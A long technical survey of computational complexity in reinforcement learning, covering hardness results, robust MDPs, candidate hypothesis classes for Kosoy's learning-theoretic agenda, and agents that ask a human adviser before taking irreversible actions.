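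The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of objects an agent represents. If an agent represents its surroundings as 30 objects, each of which can be in 10 states, there are 10^30 joint states. A machine that processed a billion billion of them per second would need about 32,000 years to go through them all once, and an agent that had to learn about each one from experience would need to visit each at least once.

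Linear MDPs avoid the table by giving the learner d features for each state and action. Every transition probability is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights, so the computing time depends on d instead of the number of states. Kernel MDPs replace the features with a measure of how similar two situations are, which can represent infinitely many features. But neither handles the 30 objects well. If the objects move independently, a joint transition probability is a product of 30 factors, and the numbers of features also multiply. Even if each object needed only two features, the joint description could need 2^30, or about a billion. Kosoy also objects that these feasible priors usually have no preference for simple hypotheses. An agent could plan for non-interacting objects one at a time, and some candidates for a richer class are languages that describe such structure.

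### Enough data but too little time

Weaker assumptions than linear transitions can be enough for learning from few observations and still leave the computation infeasible. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, studied environments where only the best achievable future reward is linear in d known features. Earlier research had shown that a number of samples polynomial in d is enough there, however many states there are. Kane and colleagues proved that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a policy within 1/4 of the optimum, even with deterministic transitions and two actions, unless NP = RP. (RP contains the problems that randomized algorithms can solve quickly with errors in one direction only. Few researchers believe that it equals NP.)

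The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with at most one solution into an environment. Each state is an assignment of true or false to the variables. The agent sees a clause that the assignment violates and flips one of its three variables. The solution must differ from the current assignment in at least one of these variables, so at least one flip always brings the agent closer to it. The agent gets a large reward for reaching the solution. If it runs out of time, it gets a reward so rarely that a fast algorithm will almost certainly never receive one that way. The proof sets the rewards so that the best achievable value depends on the distance to the solution in a way that a moderate number of features can express. An agent that found a good policy would have solved the formula.

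A somewhat stronger assumption makes a similar problem feasible. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, also assume deterministic transitions, but they require the future reward to be linear in the features under every policy, not just the best one. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret over T episodes of H steps is at most about √(d²H⁶T), where d is the number of features. With 10 features and 10 steps, the bound becomes informative after about a million episodes. Earlier algorithms under this assumption either had to solve intractable optimization problems or needed a simulator that could return to any state, because data collected under an old policy become misleading once the policy changes. Ke and colleagues instead freeze the policy in well-explored states and use only the part of each episode that follows the frozen policy, so old data stay valid.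 They ran the algorithm on standard control tasks, but their proof doesn't cover random transitions.

In these problems the agent is given its features. If it has to find them itself, part of the difficulty might come from prediction alone. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, asked whether reinforcement learning would still be hard if prediction were easy. Their agent sees rich observations, such as images, that come from a small hidden MDP. Each observation determines the hidden state, but the agent doesn't know the rule connecting them. The number of episodes it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, but the computing time of the general algorithms grows with the number itself. If the rules are neural networks with n neurons, that number is exponential in n.

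Golowich and colleagues constructed a family of such environments where learning to reach every part of the environment takes longer than predicting labels from observations, by more than any polynomial factor. The proof assumes that it is hard to recover a secret string of bits from sums of randomly chosen bits of it when almost half of the sums are wrong. They also showed, under another cryptographic assumption, that an agent with a perfect prediction routine can't always find a rewarding policy efficiently. The agent doesn't observe the hidden states directly, so it is unclear which labels it should predict, and the data it collects depend on its policy.

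### Planning for the worst case

An infra-Bayesian agent has to plan against a set of possible transition probabilities. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* calls an MDP with credal sets a supra-MDP, and operations researchers have studied nearly the same thing, the robust MDP, since the mid-2000s. Credal sets can reduce the number of states an agent has to plan over. The agent can merge many detailed states into one coarse state, use a credal set to cover whatever might happen among the detailed states, and still have a guarantee for the detailed world.

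The computing time depends mostly on whether the sets are rectangular, meaning that an imaginary adversary picks the worst distribution separately for each state, or for each state and action. If they are, the usual method needs only one change, which is that the agent uses the worst distribution in the set when it looks one step ahead. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how this adapts the classical algorithms and identifies robust MDPs with a kind of two-player game. The time also grows with the discount factor γ, by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Each pass multiplies the error by γ, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 230 passes when γ is 0.99 and about 2,300 when γ is 0.999.

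If γ is fixed, some of these problems have strongly polynomial algorithms, whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves this for sets that limit how far each single probability can shift. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) extends the result to several other families of sets with flat faces. Curved sets seem to be harder. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) gives hardness results that apply to some of them even when the agent's policy is fixed.

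*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that without rectangularity, evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard, even approximately. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the standard hard example, in which the agent has only one action. The adversary chooses n numbers between 0 and 1 that must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A very large reward pushes the adversary to set each number to 0 or 1, so finding the worst case means solving the inequalities in zeros and ones, which is integer programming.

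Uncertainty in practice is often non-rectangular, because one unknown fact affects many states. Suppose an agent must pass two gates to earn a reward of 1. The first opens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is the same unknown number between 0.2 and 0.8. In the worst case, the agent gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. An engineer could make the set rectangular by letting the adversary choose p separately at each gate, but the worst case then drops to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. An agent with a sure alternative worth 0.1 should try the gates, but with the enlarged set it would take the alternative. The enlarged set allows fast planning and the guarantee still holds, but the agent becomes more cautious.

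An agent that can plan quickly for one hypothesis may still learn slowly, because it has to search among all the hypotheses that its data have not excluded. That search makes Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for MDPs slow.

### Algorithms that call an oracle

Theorists often leave the search's running time out of the analysis by assuming an oracle, a subroutine that solves some optimization problem in one step. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it calls the oracle only a polynomial number of times and everything else it does is fast.

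*Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2026) studies a game in which, each round, a learner picks a hypothesis, an adversary picks a rule for labelling situations, and a situation is then drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution. The learner's loss depends on how far its prediction is from the adversary's label. Earlier algorithms with nearly optimal regret needed time proportional to the number of hypotheses, and the oracle-efficient alternative had regret that grew as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. The paper requires the adversary to pick its rules from a known class. If the learner's and the adversary's classes together are simple enough, an oracle-efficient algorithm can achieve regret that grows only as about √T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a regret of 100 instead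 of 1,000.

Over T rounds, the algorithm calls its oracle on the order of T² times, or about 100 million times for 10,000 rounds. On each call, the oracle receives a list of weighted situations and returns the hypothesis with the smallest weighted sum of outputs. The method also finds good strategies in some two-player games, which matters here because the worst-case rule is a game against an adversary. It works when each player's choice affects the payoff only through a single number in each situation. Earlier research had proved that no oracle-efficient algorithm exists for arbitrary games.

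The oracle's task may be the hardest part of the computation. Ke and colleagues point out that one recent algorithm for their setting relies on an oracle that can be NP-hard to implement. Golowich and colleagues complain that almost every new algorithm for their image-like environments assumes a different set of oracles, which makes the algorithms hard to compare. Some of these oracles must find the best choice against an opponent's best reply, which is harder than ordinary minimization in theory and in practice.

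When the hypotheses are neural networks, the oracle is ordinary training by gradient descent. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as practical in many cases but without worst-case guarantees. The theorem covers the rest of the algorithm, but it assumes that the oracle returns the best hypothesis or one provably close to it, which nobody can check for a trained network.

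### Does worst-case hardness matter in practice?

NP-hardness concerns the worst instances of a problem. Programs for 3-SAT routinely solve industrial formulas with very many variables, although they can fail on much smaller ones. Fitting a neural network to data is also believed to be intractable in the worst case, but people do it routinely. A hardness proof that depends only on the difficulty of prediction is therefore a poor guide to what limits real systems, which is why Golowich and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with prediction.

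The conjectures behind some lower bounds can also turn out to be false. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the 2022 result to a lower bound exponential in the number of features and steps. Its proof assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with v variables takes time exponential in v even for randomized algorithms. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted this hypothesis with a faster algorithm. The proof of the 2023 bound therefore relies on a false assumption, but the 2022 theorem is unaffected because it assumes only NP ≠ RP. The new algorithm is no help in solving formulas in practice. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its best version tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and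 clauses.

Worst-case hardness matters more to Kosoy than to most engineers, who can use a program that works on the inputs that come up in practice. A regret bound has to hold for every environment in the class, so a single family of hard environments can rule out a fast algorithm with a good bound. The remedy is to shrink the class until the hard cases are gone, as Ke and colleagues did by assuming more about the features, but the remaining class has to be rich enough to describe the world.

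Cryptographic hardness is harder to avoid because it applies to typical cases. Almost every seed of a good pseudorandom generator gives a sequence that no feasible algorithm can predict. But no competing AI could predict these sequences either, so a useful guarantee could leave them out.

Kosoy expects that some class of hypotheses lies between small MDPs, which are feasible but poor, and short programs with a polynomial time limit, which are rich but infeasible. She considers this the simplest explanation for the success of deep learning, where fairly simple and general algorithms solve many kinds of problems. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she finds it plausible that networks such as transformers already learn with something like the frugal prior. Their success is good evidence that the world has structure that fast algorithms can exploit, but weaker evidence that anyone can define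 this structure precisely enough to prove a regret bound. Golowich and colleagues remark that even for plain prediction, researchers find it hard to say what makes natural data easy to learn from.

### Approximation and the Unique Games Conjecture

Where exact planning is NP-hard, a fast algorithm might still come close to the optimum. Kosoy suggested looking for the best possible approximation ratio for Bayesian planning with traps, meaning the largest share a fast algorithm can guarantee of the Bayes-optimal policy's advantage over some baseline policy. Theorists have found such ratios for many other problems, often assuming the Unique Games Conjecture.

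A unique game has variables, each with a fixed number of possible values, and constraints that each link two variables. Under each constraint, each value of either variable allows exactly one value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because guessing the value of one variable fixes the values of all those connected to it. Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard if a few constraints must fail. Under his conjecture, with enough possible values per variable, it is NP-hard to tell games where 99% of the constraints can hold at once from games where at most 1% can, and the same is true for any percentages closer to 100 and 0.

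OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, along with a version verified by the proof checker Lean (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), separate proofs establish some of the conjecture's best-known consequences without relying on it. One concerns Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the optimum, and guaranteeing any higher percentage has now been proved NP-hard.

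For the junctions leading to Heaven or Hell, the best ratio is also known to be 7/8. An agent that turns at random achieves it, because it misses all three lucky turns with probability only 1/8. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s, without assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, that no fast algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP. If each world has only two lucky turns, the problem becomes Max-2-SAT, for which a fast algorithm guarantees about 94% of the optimum. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that no fast algorithm can do better, and this limit now depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

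These examples are special cases, so they only limit what an algorithm for Bayesian planning in general could guarantee. Finding the best general ratio would still require designing an algorithm and proving a matching lower bound. Kosoy also notes that finding the Bayes-optimal policy may be harder than anything in NP, perhaps PSPACE-hard, which would make an optimal ratio much less likely to be attainable.

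A good ratio might do little for safety anyway. In the example with two lucky turns, an agent with 94% of the best achievable reward could still end up in Hell in 6% of the possible worlds, even if some list of turns leads to Heaven in all of them. To deal with traps, Kosoy has therefore also studied agents that can ask a human for help before they do something irreversible.

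## The search for a class of hypotheses that is both rich and fast

According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a frugal prior has to meet four requirements at once:

1. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight.
2. It contains models sophisticated enough for the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the hypothesis's description and of the history so far.
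4. If there are no traps, an algorithm that starts without knowing the true hypothesis can learn it in polynomial time with a good regret bound.

The Solomonoff prior favours simplicity and is rich, while small MDPs allow fast planning and learning. Nobody has yet found a class with all four properties.

The password game rules out a regret bound that is always polynomial in the length of the description, which makes it hard to say what a good bound would be. Kosoy proposes dividing the description into structure and noise. Any string can be written as a program plus an input to that program. Among the pairs whose total length is nearly as short as possible, the length of the shortest program measures how much structure the string has. For a lock, the program would contain the rules and the input would be the digits. The agent would have to learn the rules quickly, but the bound would not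 penalize it for not knowing the digits, much as ordinary regret does not penalize a gambler for not knowing how the next coin will land. Kosoy hopes for such a bound but does not present one as a theorem.

### Independent parts and separate time scales

Kosoy's language of compositional polytope-MDPs builds large environments from small ones with two operations. The first places parts side by side, each running at its own pace without affecting the others. The second stacks processes by time scale, so that a slow process responds to the long-run behaviour of a fast one. An algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the environment's description.

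Consider a workshop with 20 machines, each of which is sharp or blunt. Every hour, the agent runs each sharp machine either slowly or fast:

- A slow machine makes 1 unit of output and goes blunt with probability 1/10.
- A fast machine makes 2 units of output and 1 unit of smoke, and goes blunt with probability 1/2.

Sharpening a blunt machine takes an hour. The town is either friendly or hostile, and it pays less for the output when hostile. Its mood changes over months, and the chance that it turns hostile rises in proportion to the average amount of smoke.

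A full list of joint states has 2^20 × 2 entries, or about 2 million, each with up to 2^20 combinations of speeds. The composed description needs about 125 numbers, even if every machine has its own output, smoke and risk of going blunt at each of its two speeds. That is six numbers for each of the 20 machines and about five for the town.

Planning is also much faster. A machine that always runs slowly is sharp 10/11 of the time, so it makes 10/11 of a unit of output per hour and no smoke. One that always runs fast is sharp 2/3 of the time and makes 4/3 units of output and 2/3 of a unit of smoke per hour. By mixing the two speeds, the agent can get any average on the line between these points. With more options, the possible averages fill a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. Smoke doesn't reduce pay now but may reduce it later, so the slow process assigns it a long-run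 penalty. If the penalty for a unit of smoke is greater than the value of 7/11 of a unit of output, the machine should run slowly. The agent can calculate this penalty for each mood and then set the machines one at a time. Each round of the calculation compares 2 × 20 × 2 = 80 options rather than going through 2 million states.

Kosoy considers the time hierarchy a natural way to formalize instrumental values, which things have only as means to something else. The price of smoke is an example. The calculation assumes that the machines settle into their long-run averages well before the town's mood changes.

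It also assumes that the machines don't interact. If a single mechanic had to sharpen them all, the agent couldn't set each one separately. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, who proved that planning with hidden states is PSPACE-hard, later proved the same for a general class of scheduling problems of this kind. So the language is fast partly because it leaves out most of what makes the world complicated. Kosoy's list of further work includes more operations, regret bounds, an infra-Bayesian version and a way to connect the agent's raw observations to the states.

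Researchers outside the agenda have also studied how to compose MDPs. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, replace the usual estimate of future reward with a prediction of where and when a plan will end. They optimize each plan's probability of reaching a goal without violating a constraint. An agent can then chain plans, since each one begins where the previous one ends. Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu (2025), in *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, look for the minimal assumptions under which a designer can break a task into MDPs and reliably put them back together. Both papers concern how to describe and combine tasks, but a frugal prior would also need a fast way to learn a composed environment that the agent doesn't know in advance.

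### Automata built from diagrams

String machines, another of Kosoy's languages, can describe parts that do interact. Their basic components are transducers, which read an input, pass through a finite number of internal states and write an output. A diagram shows how the output of one transducer feeds into others.

Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, explain the advantage of a diagram over an ordinary table. If an automaton runs n small tests at once, its number of states can grow exponentially with n, while a list of the tests grows only in proportion to n. For example, a single automaton that checks whether a text repeats every 20 letters must store the last 20 letters, which takes at least 26^20 states, or about 2 × 10^28. A diagram can use 20 smaller automata, one for letters 1, 21, 41 and so on, another for letters 2, 22, 42 and so on.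 Each needs about 20 × 27 = 540 states to track its position in the cycle and store one letter, so the whole diagram has about 11,000 states.

A diagram can also contain a special vertex that receives another diagram and runs it, so string machines can build other string machines as they run. If the number of levels of building is unlimited, they can carry out any computation, and the problem of programs that never halt returns. The number of levels allowed therefore controls how expressive the language is.

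But a machine with few levels can still be slow. If a transducer doubles its stored text with every letter it reads, an input of 40 letters gives more than a trillion letters of output. According to the forum version of *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, the framework originally had nothing to rule out such growth, and no bounds on running time that held regardless of how a machine was represented. To fix this, Cataltepe and Kosoy assign every piece of input and output a degree, which works like a size, and limit how transducers can increase it. They prove that certain conditions guarantee polynomial running time, even for machines that build other machines.

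These results cover only deterministic machines and the time it takes to run them. Planning can be much harder. Dexter Kozen proved in the 1970s that deciding whether all the automata in a list accept some common input is PSPACE-complete. An environment that gives a reward for such an input has a short diagram, and checking an input is quick, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best policy in general unless P = PSPACE. The language will therefore need restrictions beyond those that make the machines run fast if it is to be used in reinforcement learning. Kosoy lists the language's expressive power and its planning and learning algorithms as open problems.

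The amount of data may be less of an obstacle. *Automata Cascades* (2022) studies automata made of components in a row, each of which reads the input and the states of the components before it. The number of examples a learner needs depends on the components and not on the number of joint states, which can grow exponentially with the number of components. For example, 20 components with two states each have about a million joint states. If each component comes from a list of 1,000, there are 10^60 possible cascades, but the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of that number, which is only about 200 bits. How a computer would search through 10^60 cascades is a separate problem.

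### Infra-Bayesian logic

Polytope-MDPs and string machines describe ordinary environments and would need to be extended to credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. In infra-Bayesian logic, each statement already stands for a credal set. "And" gives the intersection of two sets, and "or" gives the smallest closed convex set that contains both. A list of statements can describe an environment while leaving parts of it unspecified, and a prior can give shorter lists more weight.

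*Infra-Bayesian Logic*, an attempt to work out the details, includes an example in which the agent observes nothing and has only one action, which is meant to swap two states but can fail. Suppose the agent knows its initial state, and each swap may fail with any probability up to 10%. After ten steps, the agent can be sure only that its probability of being in the expected state is at least 0.9^10, or about 35%. The logic can express this growing ignorance with a few statements about a single step.

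The essay gives no working semantics for the higher-order version, which allows statements about statements. One difficulty is that "and" can be discontinuous. Suppose one statement fixes a quantity at exactly 0.5 and another fixes it at 0.5 plus a small gap. The statements contradict each other for any gap above zero, but agree completely when the gap is zero. The most natural semantics requires "and" to be continuous, so it fails, as do the alternatives tried in the essay. A first-order version restricted to finite sets works and covers all the essay's examples.

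Even for this version, nobody has shown that planning or learning is fast. A prior over lists of statements must also discard lists that contradict themselves, and finding them may take a lot of computing. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions hints that the simplest, propositional version might be easier to compute with than ordinary propositional logic, but it is unclear whether this is true.

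### Regular decision processes

Most theorems in reinforcement learning assume that the agent already knows what the states are. An agent in the real world has to find out which features of its history matter. Ronald Ortner and colleagues proved a regret bound for an agent that doesn't know the right representation, but the bound grows with the number of possible representations. With only 100 yes-or-no observations, there are 2^100 possible histories and 2^(2^100) ways to sort them into two states.

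In a regular decision process, a finite automaton must be able to compute the state from the history. For example, a door might open on every third knock. The agent sees only whether the door is open, but it can work out the state by counting knocks, which takes an automaton with only three states. Once the agent knows the automaton, it can plan as in an ordinary MDP, in time polynomial in the number of states.

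Learning the automaton is harder. Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo gave an algorithm for it, but had to assume that an agent acting at random has a high probability of reaching every state. The assumption holds for the door but fails for the password game, even though a 20-digit password needs only about 20 states. Kosoy calls it "clearly insufficiently general" but an interesting starting point. It would also exclude most tasks that take skill, because random actions almost never complete a long sequence of correct steps.

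The table shows which of the four requirements each candidate meets.

| Candidate | Favours simple hypotheses | Rich enough | Fast planning | Fast learning with a good bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional polytope-MDPs | Yes, by length of description | No, since parts side by side can't interact | Yes | Not proved |
| String machines | Yes, by size of diagram | Probably, with enough levels | Not in general | Not proved |
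| First-order infra-Bayesian logic | Yes, by length of theory | Unclear, finite sets only | Not proved | Not proved |
| Regular decision processes | Only by number of states | No, since a realistic model needs too many states | Yes, for few states | Only if random actions reach every state |

The agenda's theorems from 2025 and 2026 provide better tools for analysing a class of hypotheses, but none of them provides a class that is both rich and fast. These theorems are Appel and Kosoy's general regret bounds, those in Kosoy's paper on ambiguous online learning, and Kosoy and Pathak's results on bandits.

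Such a class might not exist. Kosoy thinks it does, mainly because of the success of deep learning, but *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* also sketches a more abstract argument. Suppose no finite program describes the environment, but a finite program does describe a policy that is optimal there in the long run. If the policy were optimal in no other environment, "the environment where this policy is optimal" would be a finite description after all. So the policy must be optimal in infinitely many environments, which makes it a learning algorithm for an infinite class.

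The argument doesn't establish how large or varied this class is. The other environments might differ from the first only in ways that don't affect the reward. The sketch also puts no limit on computation. Kosoy thinks it should be possible to limit memory, but that further limits might require the frugal prior itself.

### Agents that learn about computations

Even a class that met all four requirements would not solve planning with traps, which is NP-hard for a list of small deterministic MDPs. Kosoy proposes a metacognitive agent for this problem. The agent can run any program and see the output, in addition to acting in the world and observing it. It has beliefs about what programs will output and learns from the results, just as it learns about the world from observations.

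Suppose the agent has learned from a few observations that its surroundings follow a certain short program, but the program takes an hour to run and the agent has one second for each decision. A much longer program computes the same function in a tenth of a second. The agent would need a huge number of observations to discover the long program from them alone. But in its idle time it can run both programs on many inputs and learn that they agree. It then has a model that is fast enough to use, and getting it took extra computing time instead of extra observations.

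The same ability could help with traps. A wrong action in the world may be irreversible, but Kosoy assumes that running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent can learn about computations by trial and error. In the example with 100 junctions and 400 possible worlds, it could simulate any list of turns in every world before taking a step. It might find that turning left at every even-numbered junction leads to Heaven in nearly all the worlds. It would then have only the other turns to choose.

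This doesn't get around NP-hardness, because some sets of worlds have no pattern that a fast agent could find. Kosoy therefore proposes a guarantee that applies only when the agent's current beliefs can be replaced by a simpler description that makes planning feasible and belongs to a class the agent can learn. In those cases, the agent should find the description and do about as well as it allows. This would be much weaker than Bayes-optimal planning, but it might be enough in a world with a lot of structure.

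Kosoy has sketched this guarantee but not proved it. A proof needs a class of hypotheses about computations and an efficient way to learn within that class. No program can predict the output of every program, so the agent's hypotheses can never include the complete truth, which makes this another nonrealizable setting. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests building on a successful method for learning automata. The learner can query what the unknown automaton does with a particular input, or it can propose an automaton and request an input on which the proposal is wrong. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in the number of states.

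A metacognitive agent can answer a question of the first kind by running a program. It can answer one of the second kind by using its proposed automaton to keep making predictions until a prediction fails. But an automaton with a short diagram may have exponentially many states, so Kosoy would like the number of questions to depend on the size of the diagram rather than the number of states. It is not known whether this is possible, or whether the agent could use what it learns for Bayesian planning.

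Kosoy has compared metacognitive agents with Garrabrant induction, also called logical induction, which already learns about computations that it has no time to finish. Garrabrant induction guarantees good probabilities, but a metacognitive agent should have a guarantee about how well it achieves its goals. Garrabrant induction's guarantees are also asymptotic, with no useful rates, so its probabilities could stay poor for longer than any computer will run. This is partly because it learns from theorems in a fixed order. An agent that needs to know whether two particular programs agree should test those two rather than wait for the answer to appear in a list of everything provable. Kosoy also wants metacognitive agents to use what they have learned to improve how they learn, which Garrabrant induction doesn't do.

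In 2025, Appel and Kosoy partly closed this gap by giving explicit rates for a related method, a prediction market. But their market predicts observations rather than the results of computations.

An agent with metacognition would still need a frugal prior for its hypotheses about computations. Kosoy again suggests string machines as the starting point for that prior.

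## Algorithms that avoid irreversible mistakes by asking a human

An agent can use simulations to detect a trap only if its model of the world already contains the trap. An agent that doesn't know which of its actions is fatal needs another source of information, and several researchers have studied agents that get it from a human.

As the example of Heaven and Hell showed, such an agent can't be sure of low regret if it acts alone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version with two actions, a and b. In one environment, the agent earns 1 per round as long as it plays a, but once it plays b it earns 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. Let p be the probability that the agent plays a in the first round. It has no data yet, so p is the same in both environments. Over T rounds, the expected regret from this first choice is about (1 − p)T if a is the safe action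 and about pT if b is. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T in at least one environment, whatever the agent's algorithm or computing power.

Theorists who allow for traps sometimes compare the agent only with what it could still have achieved from the states it reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent that has gone to Hell counts as successful by that standard, because all its actions there are equally bad.

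### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's agent has a human adviser who can take the same actions as the agent. In each round, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the adviser. If it delegates, the adviser acts, and the agent sees which action the adviser chose and what happened. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes an MDP with finitely many states and how the adviser behaves in every state.

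The adviser must meet two conditions in every state. They must never take an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run, so they never enter a trap. They must also take an optimal action with probability greater than some number ε. In the example with a and b, such an adviser always plays the safe action, so the agent learns which action is safe by delegating once.

In general, the agent repeats these steps:

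1. By posterior sampling, it draws a hypothesis and adopts the best policy for it for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on its list. If every one of them gives the adviser some chance of taking that action in the current state, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs on the new state and, if it delegated, on the adviser's choice.
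4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

An action that leads into a trap fails the check as long as the true hypothesis is on the list, because the adviser would never take it. This also closes a gap in the protection against malign hypotheses, since a malign hypothesis might need to mislead an agent only once. The agent may draw a malign hypothesis and follow its policy for a while, but a fatal action in that policy would still fail the check.

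The threshold η makes the agent take small risks. The probability that it ever discards the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), or 0.9% with 10 hypotheses and an η of 0.001. A lower threshold is safer but makes the agent ask more questions. Each delegation gives the agent, on average, an amount of information at least of the order of ηε. Its initial uncertainty is only ln N, so it delegates at most about (ln N)/(ηε) times. With the same N and η and an ε of 0.1, that is about 23,000 times.

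The agent can learn to act much better than its adviser. If no action is dangerous, even an adviser who acts at random meets both conditions, provided ε is small enough. Kosoy's agent still learns to act optimally with such an adviser, although an agent that always delegated would do badly.

### What the guarantee costs

Kosoy uses a discount factor, which gives the agent an effective horizon of n rounds. Total regret grows as n^(3/4) and the number of delegations as n^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer therefore cuts the bound on average regret per round to a tenth and requires only about ten times as many delegations.

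But the bound is very loose for horizons of ordinary length. Leaving out a constant, the average loss per round is at most

(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) / n)^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and t measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. With 10 hypotheses, 5 actions, an ε of 0.1 and a t of 9, the bound is uninformative until the horizon reaches about 350 million rounds. With 100 hypotheses, it takes about 700 trillion. Kosoy expects that other kinds of bound are possible, for example in terms of the numbers of states and actions.

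The computing time is modest if the list is short. The agent can work out the best policy for each small MDP in advance, and in each round it goes through the list at most a few times per action. It never looks for the Bayes-optimal policy, which is NP-hard to approximate when there are traps. But a list rich enough to describe the world would be far too long to go through. The proof also assumes that the list includes the true environment, which by Kosoy's own argument is never the case for a practical agent.

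### Situations that never repeat

If there are finitely many states, an adviser could eventually show the agent what to do in each one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that may never see the same situation twice. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to avoid catastrophe in all T rounds with nearly the same probability as its adviser.

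An ordinary regret bound is too weak to prevent irreversible mistakes, because it only makes the average chance of catastrophe per round approach zero, and the total chance over all rounds has to approach zero too. Suppose the chance per round is 1/√T, where T is the total number of rounds. With 10,000 rounds, the chance is 1% per round, and the agent survives them all with probability about 2 × 10^(−44).

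The agent must also be able to apply advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that copying what the adviser did in a similar situation raises the risk by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations are random points on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and the safe one of two actions varies from section to section with no pattern. With an L of 1, a wrong action causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000, and half that on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times and survives with a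 probability of about 1 in 77,000, whereas its adviser would certainly have survived. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, if the share of rounds in which an agent asks a question shrinks to zero, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

The agent can succeed if the adviser's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension and that situations don't cluster too tightly. (The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of two actions.) An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent asks for help unless the adviser took that action in a similar enough earlier situation. This check limits the harm each mistake can do. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the agent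 also asks at random now and then so that the algorithm keeps improving.

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to MDPs with infinitely many states, traps and no fresh starts. They compare the agent with an adviser who starts from the same state and acts alone, so an agent that goes to Hell when the adviser would have gone to Heaven has the full regret. The algorithm is unchanged and never uses the rewards, so its guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The proof applies this guarantee to definitions based on the probabilities of reaching particular states, which shows that the agent ends up in states about as good as the adviser's.

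Regret and the number of questions both grow at most as about T^((2D+1)/(2D+2)), where T is the number of rounds and D is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound gives about 32,000 questions in a million rounds for one dimension, or 3% of rounds. For ten dimensions it gives about 530,000, or 53%, and the share falls to 10% only after 10^22 rounds. Plaut and colleagues think that starting the agent with existing data could reduce these numbers substantially.

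Computing time is a further obstacle. The learning algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a finite list that approximates the whole class. For a million rounds in one dimension and a VC dimension of 10, the 2024 paper's bound on the list's length is about 10^56. The time grows polynomially with the number of rounds but exponentially with the VC dimension. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

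An algorithm that calls a training routine instead of keeping a list might help. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych and Block, 2026) gives one that needs a single call per round and has regret of order √T. But the paper doesn't deal with irreversible mistakes, and Plaut and colleagues found that regret of order √T in this part of the algorithm is too high for their proof.

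### Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

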